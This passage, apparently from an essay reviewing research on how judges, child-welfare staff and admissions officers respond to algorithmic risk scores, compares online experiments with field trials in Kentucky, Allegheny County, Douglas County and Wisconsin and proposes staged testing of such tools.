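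Better statistical predictions are unlikely to explain the increase, since the judges had the scores all along. A recommendation might still have lowered a judge's estimate of the risk if she took it as a sign that experts considered the score reassuring. Albright instead suggests that judges expected less blame for mistakes because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant caused trouble. McLaughlin and Spiess include this fear of blame in their theory. Albright's explanation supports Green and Chen's warning that a tool can change more than predictions, but the mechanism and direction are different. Green and Chen's loan participants became more cautious after seeing percentages alone, whereas Kentucky's judges became more lenient after receiving official support for leniency.

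### Can officials tell good advice from bad?

In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. A software fault then made some scores wrong, mainly because the tool recorded zeros where a family did have a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and found that most of those staff had seen were correct or nearly so.

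Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when the score was high enough that they needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found slight automation bias in the cases that required approval, but staff still overrode most of the incorrect recommendations and avoided overlooking cases in which the tool had underestimated the risk.

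Green and Chen's online participants had almost no way to spot a poor prediction, because the profile contained little that the algorithm had not already used. This may explain why they relied as much on an algorithm's worse predictions as on its better ones, a finding that seems to contradict the hotline result. The hotline staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, including the history that the faulty tool had missed. The fault therefore created conditions close to those of the fairer test suggested earlier, in which a careful reader could have found the error.

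However, staff can override a wrong score without recognising that it is wrong. Suppose a worker never looks at the score and investigates 70% of families whose correct score is high and 30% of those whose correct score is low. She will appear to follow high scores 70% of the time when they are correct but only 30% of the time when they are mistaken. She would seem good at spotting errors even though she used only her own judgement.

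Staff gave the tool some weight, since their decisions moved closer to its assessments after the county introduced it. They may have combined the score with what they already knew, without suspecting a fault. That may be good enough for the families involved, but failing to notice faults matters more for an agency that relies on staff to report when a tool has broken down. The families with wrong scores may also have differed from the others, since mistakenly recording a zero produces a wrong score only if the correct number isn't zero.

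Officials probably also vary in this skill. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges improved on the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse than the algorithm. The better judges released fewer defendants accused of violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of trouble before trial. Averaging over all judges would hide this difference, just as averaging over all crowd workers would.

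The admissions experiment tested whether officials follow a score simply because they see it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two almost equally accurate models on slightly different years of data. Each model predicted an applicant's chance of admission and converted it into a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, by about two points on average. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

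Applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when officers saw the higher of the two scores, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, Vaccaro and Waldo's altered scores had clearly shifted crowd workers' ratings. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions depended little on which score they saw, but that is hard to establish at a university that admits so few people. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, and the true effect could plausibly be as large as 1.1 points, so the data can't rule out that showing the higher score raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

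The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the score was meant mainly to help them decide which applications to read first. Every officer saw a score, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one changed what they valued in an applicant.

### Do responses differ by race?

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. It also cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that Virginia judges gave black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score. These results broadly agree with the online experiment in *Disparate Interactions*, where participants responded to the advice in ways that were less favorable to black defendants. However, the online difference appeared mainly when the advice raised participants' risk estimates, whereas the Kentucky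 difference appeared when the advice was lenient.

Part of the gap in Kentucky has a cause that an online experiment would miss. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Suppose each of two counties has 100 defendants with a recommendation for leniency:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Judges follow the recommendation |
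|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 80 | 20 | 70% of the time |
| County B | 40 | 60 | 50% of the time |

Even if judges in each county treat both races alike, 63% of the white defendants get the recommended leniency, compared with 55% of the black defendants. In Kentucky, judges also treated black and white defendants differently within counties, so the uneven use of the tool explains only part of the gap there.

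The Wisconsin trial showed no clear racial effect. Among men, the judge required a cash bond from 28.7% of non-white and 24.1% of white defendants without the assessment, and from 29.9% and 26.6% with it. The gap was slightly narrower with the assessment, but the margin of error for the change runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 8. Green and Chen's estimates of how much scores widened the gap, from 0.6 to 1.9 points, are well within that range. There were stronger signs of a difference by sex, because the judge required cash bonds from fewer women and slightly more men when the assessment was available.

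In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues found that racial gaps neither widened nor narrowed after the tool was introduced. Staff produced smaller gaps than the algorithm alone would have. Lee and colleagues cite a separate study by Hao-Fei Cheng and others, which estimated that staff reduced the gap in how often the county investigated black and white children from 20% to 9%.

The evidence therefore doesn't support predicting that officials in general will use scores differently depending on a person's race. The results from Kentucky and Virginia show that this can happen, and even a large trial may be too small to detect the modest differences found in online experiments.

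### What happens between the score and the decision

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare record of officials discussing a score as they used it. Teams in Douglas County meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter care within two years. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports.

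A high score changed the team's decision only twice, both times from not investigating to investigating. The workers accepted a score without question when it matched their own view and usually explained it away when it didn't, for example by saying that the tool relied too much on a family's past or left out the current report. They were right that it left out the current report, because the tool used only historical records.

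Across the meetings, scores and decisions had no clear association. This suggests that the workers were judging something other than what the tool predicted, which was the chance of a child entering care over two years. They had to decide whether this particular report called for action now. The lack of a clear association does not measure the score's effect, since teams that never saw a score might also investigate high-scoring families more often.

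Several features of the work help to explain why the score had so little influence, and most online experiments leave them out:

- **Time and information.** Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, discussing the family's history and the details of the allegation. Fogliato and colleagues' crowd workers had spent a median of ten seconds on each short profile.
- **An earlier decision.** The county told teams to consult the score only after reaching an initial view as a group. Online, people who gave an estimate first ended up closer to the algorithm, but a team that has argued its way to a decision in front of colleagues may be less willing to change it.
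- **Supervisors.** One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a case because of the score. A number can therefore influence people who don't believe it, if they expect their manager to.
- **Training.** The workers had three hours of it, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't understand what the scores meant.

The screen displayed both the score and the percentage of children with that score who entered care, but the teams discussed only the score. One team found a score of 8 unhelpful because it was near the middle of the scale, although it meant the child had less than a 5% chance of entering care. Green and Chen's participants saw only a percentage, so they could not have made this mistake.

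The workers knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more eager to show independent judgement. The larger trial that included these meetings also gives some reason to interpret them carefully. Eiermann and colleagues report that workers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, possibly because they feared missing a child in danger. This resembles the extra caution of Green and Chen's loan participants, but here too the workers may have come to see those children as at greater risk.

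Some officials hardly look at the tool. Pruss interviewed 15 judges and eight other officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool introduced in 2020, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. After years of public criticism, the state had reduced what judges saw to a suggestion that they seek more information about some offenders. Many judges knew little about the tool, and counties had their own habits about when to order reports with that information. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, but those who did were probably more familiar with risk assessment than their colleagues, so the interviews may well understate how many judges ignored the tool.

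An online experiment shows every participant the score, so it measures the score's effect on people who see it. If only half of officials look at the score, its average effect will be about half as large, even if those who do respond exactly as crowd workers do.

Judges' use of risk scores also changes over time. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges appeared to rely on the scores less over the years. In Kentucky, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessment mandatory, according to The Intercept (2020), but Pruss reports that the tool did not ultimately increase the total number of releases. A participant who judges 30 cases in one sitting of an online experiment has no time to lose interest in a tool or see it fail, and no reason to return to old habits.

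### From crowd workers to courts

Green and Chen defend the use of lay participants partly by arguing that their behaviour has closely matched that of judges. The match is reasonable for broad tendencies. Both groups become harsher towards people with high scores and more lenient towards those with low ones, though almost anyone who takes a score seriously would do that. Both also often fall short of the advice. The match is weaker where it would be more useful, since online experiments did not predict that judges would use scores less over time or that hotline staff would override so many wrong ones. No one has shown that officials weigh risk as the participants did, because no field study has measured the risk officials perceived.

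The proposal to test tools in stages is more persuasive than the claim that lay people and judges behave alike. An agency would first test a tool on lay people, then on officials with hypothetical cases, and finally in practice. Each stage costs more than the last and exposes more people to harm, so it makes sense to find simple faults early. A test on crowd workers could have shown Douglas County within days that readers ignore the percentage when a score is next to it.

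A bad result with lay people is a reason to change the design or test it on officials, but not always to abandon it, because officials may know enough to correct the problem. Unexpected field findings, such as the effect of recommendations in Kentucky, should also lead to online experiments, which can vary the score and the recommendation separately to find out which one matters.

The final stage can be simple. Dane County ran a randomised trial with case numbers and printouts, and many courts could do the same when they introduce a tool. They should also keep measuring after the first year, in case officials stop using the tool.

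Such a trial could also measure perceived risk. In a random tenth of cases, the court could ask the judge to write down her own estimate of the risk before deciding, whether or not she had seen a score. Comparing these cases with the rest would show whether being asked changed her decisions. With 1,891 cases, the court would collect about 95 estimates made with a score and 95 without. If judges' estimates vary as much as those of Green and Chen's participants, that would be enough to detect a shift of about nine points in average perceived risk, so the trial could detect a change as large as the 14-point fall in the loan experiment but not one as small as the 1.7-point fall in the pretrial experiment. Judges might refuse because a written estimate could give a lawyer grounds for an appeal, so the court would probably have to keep the estimates out of the case file.
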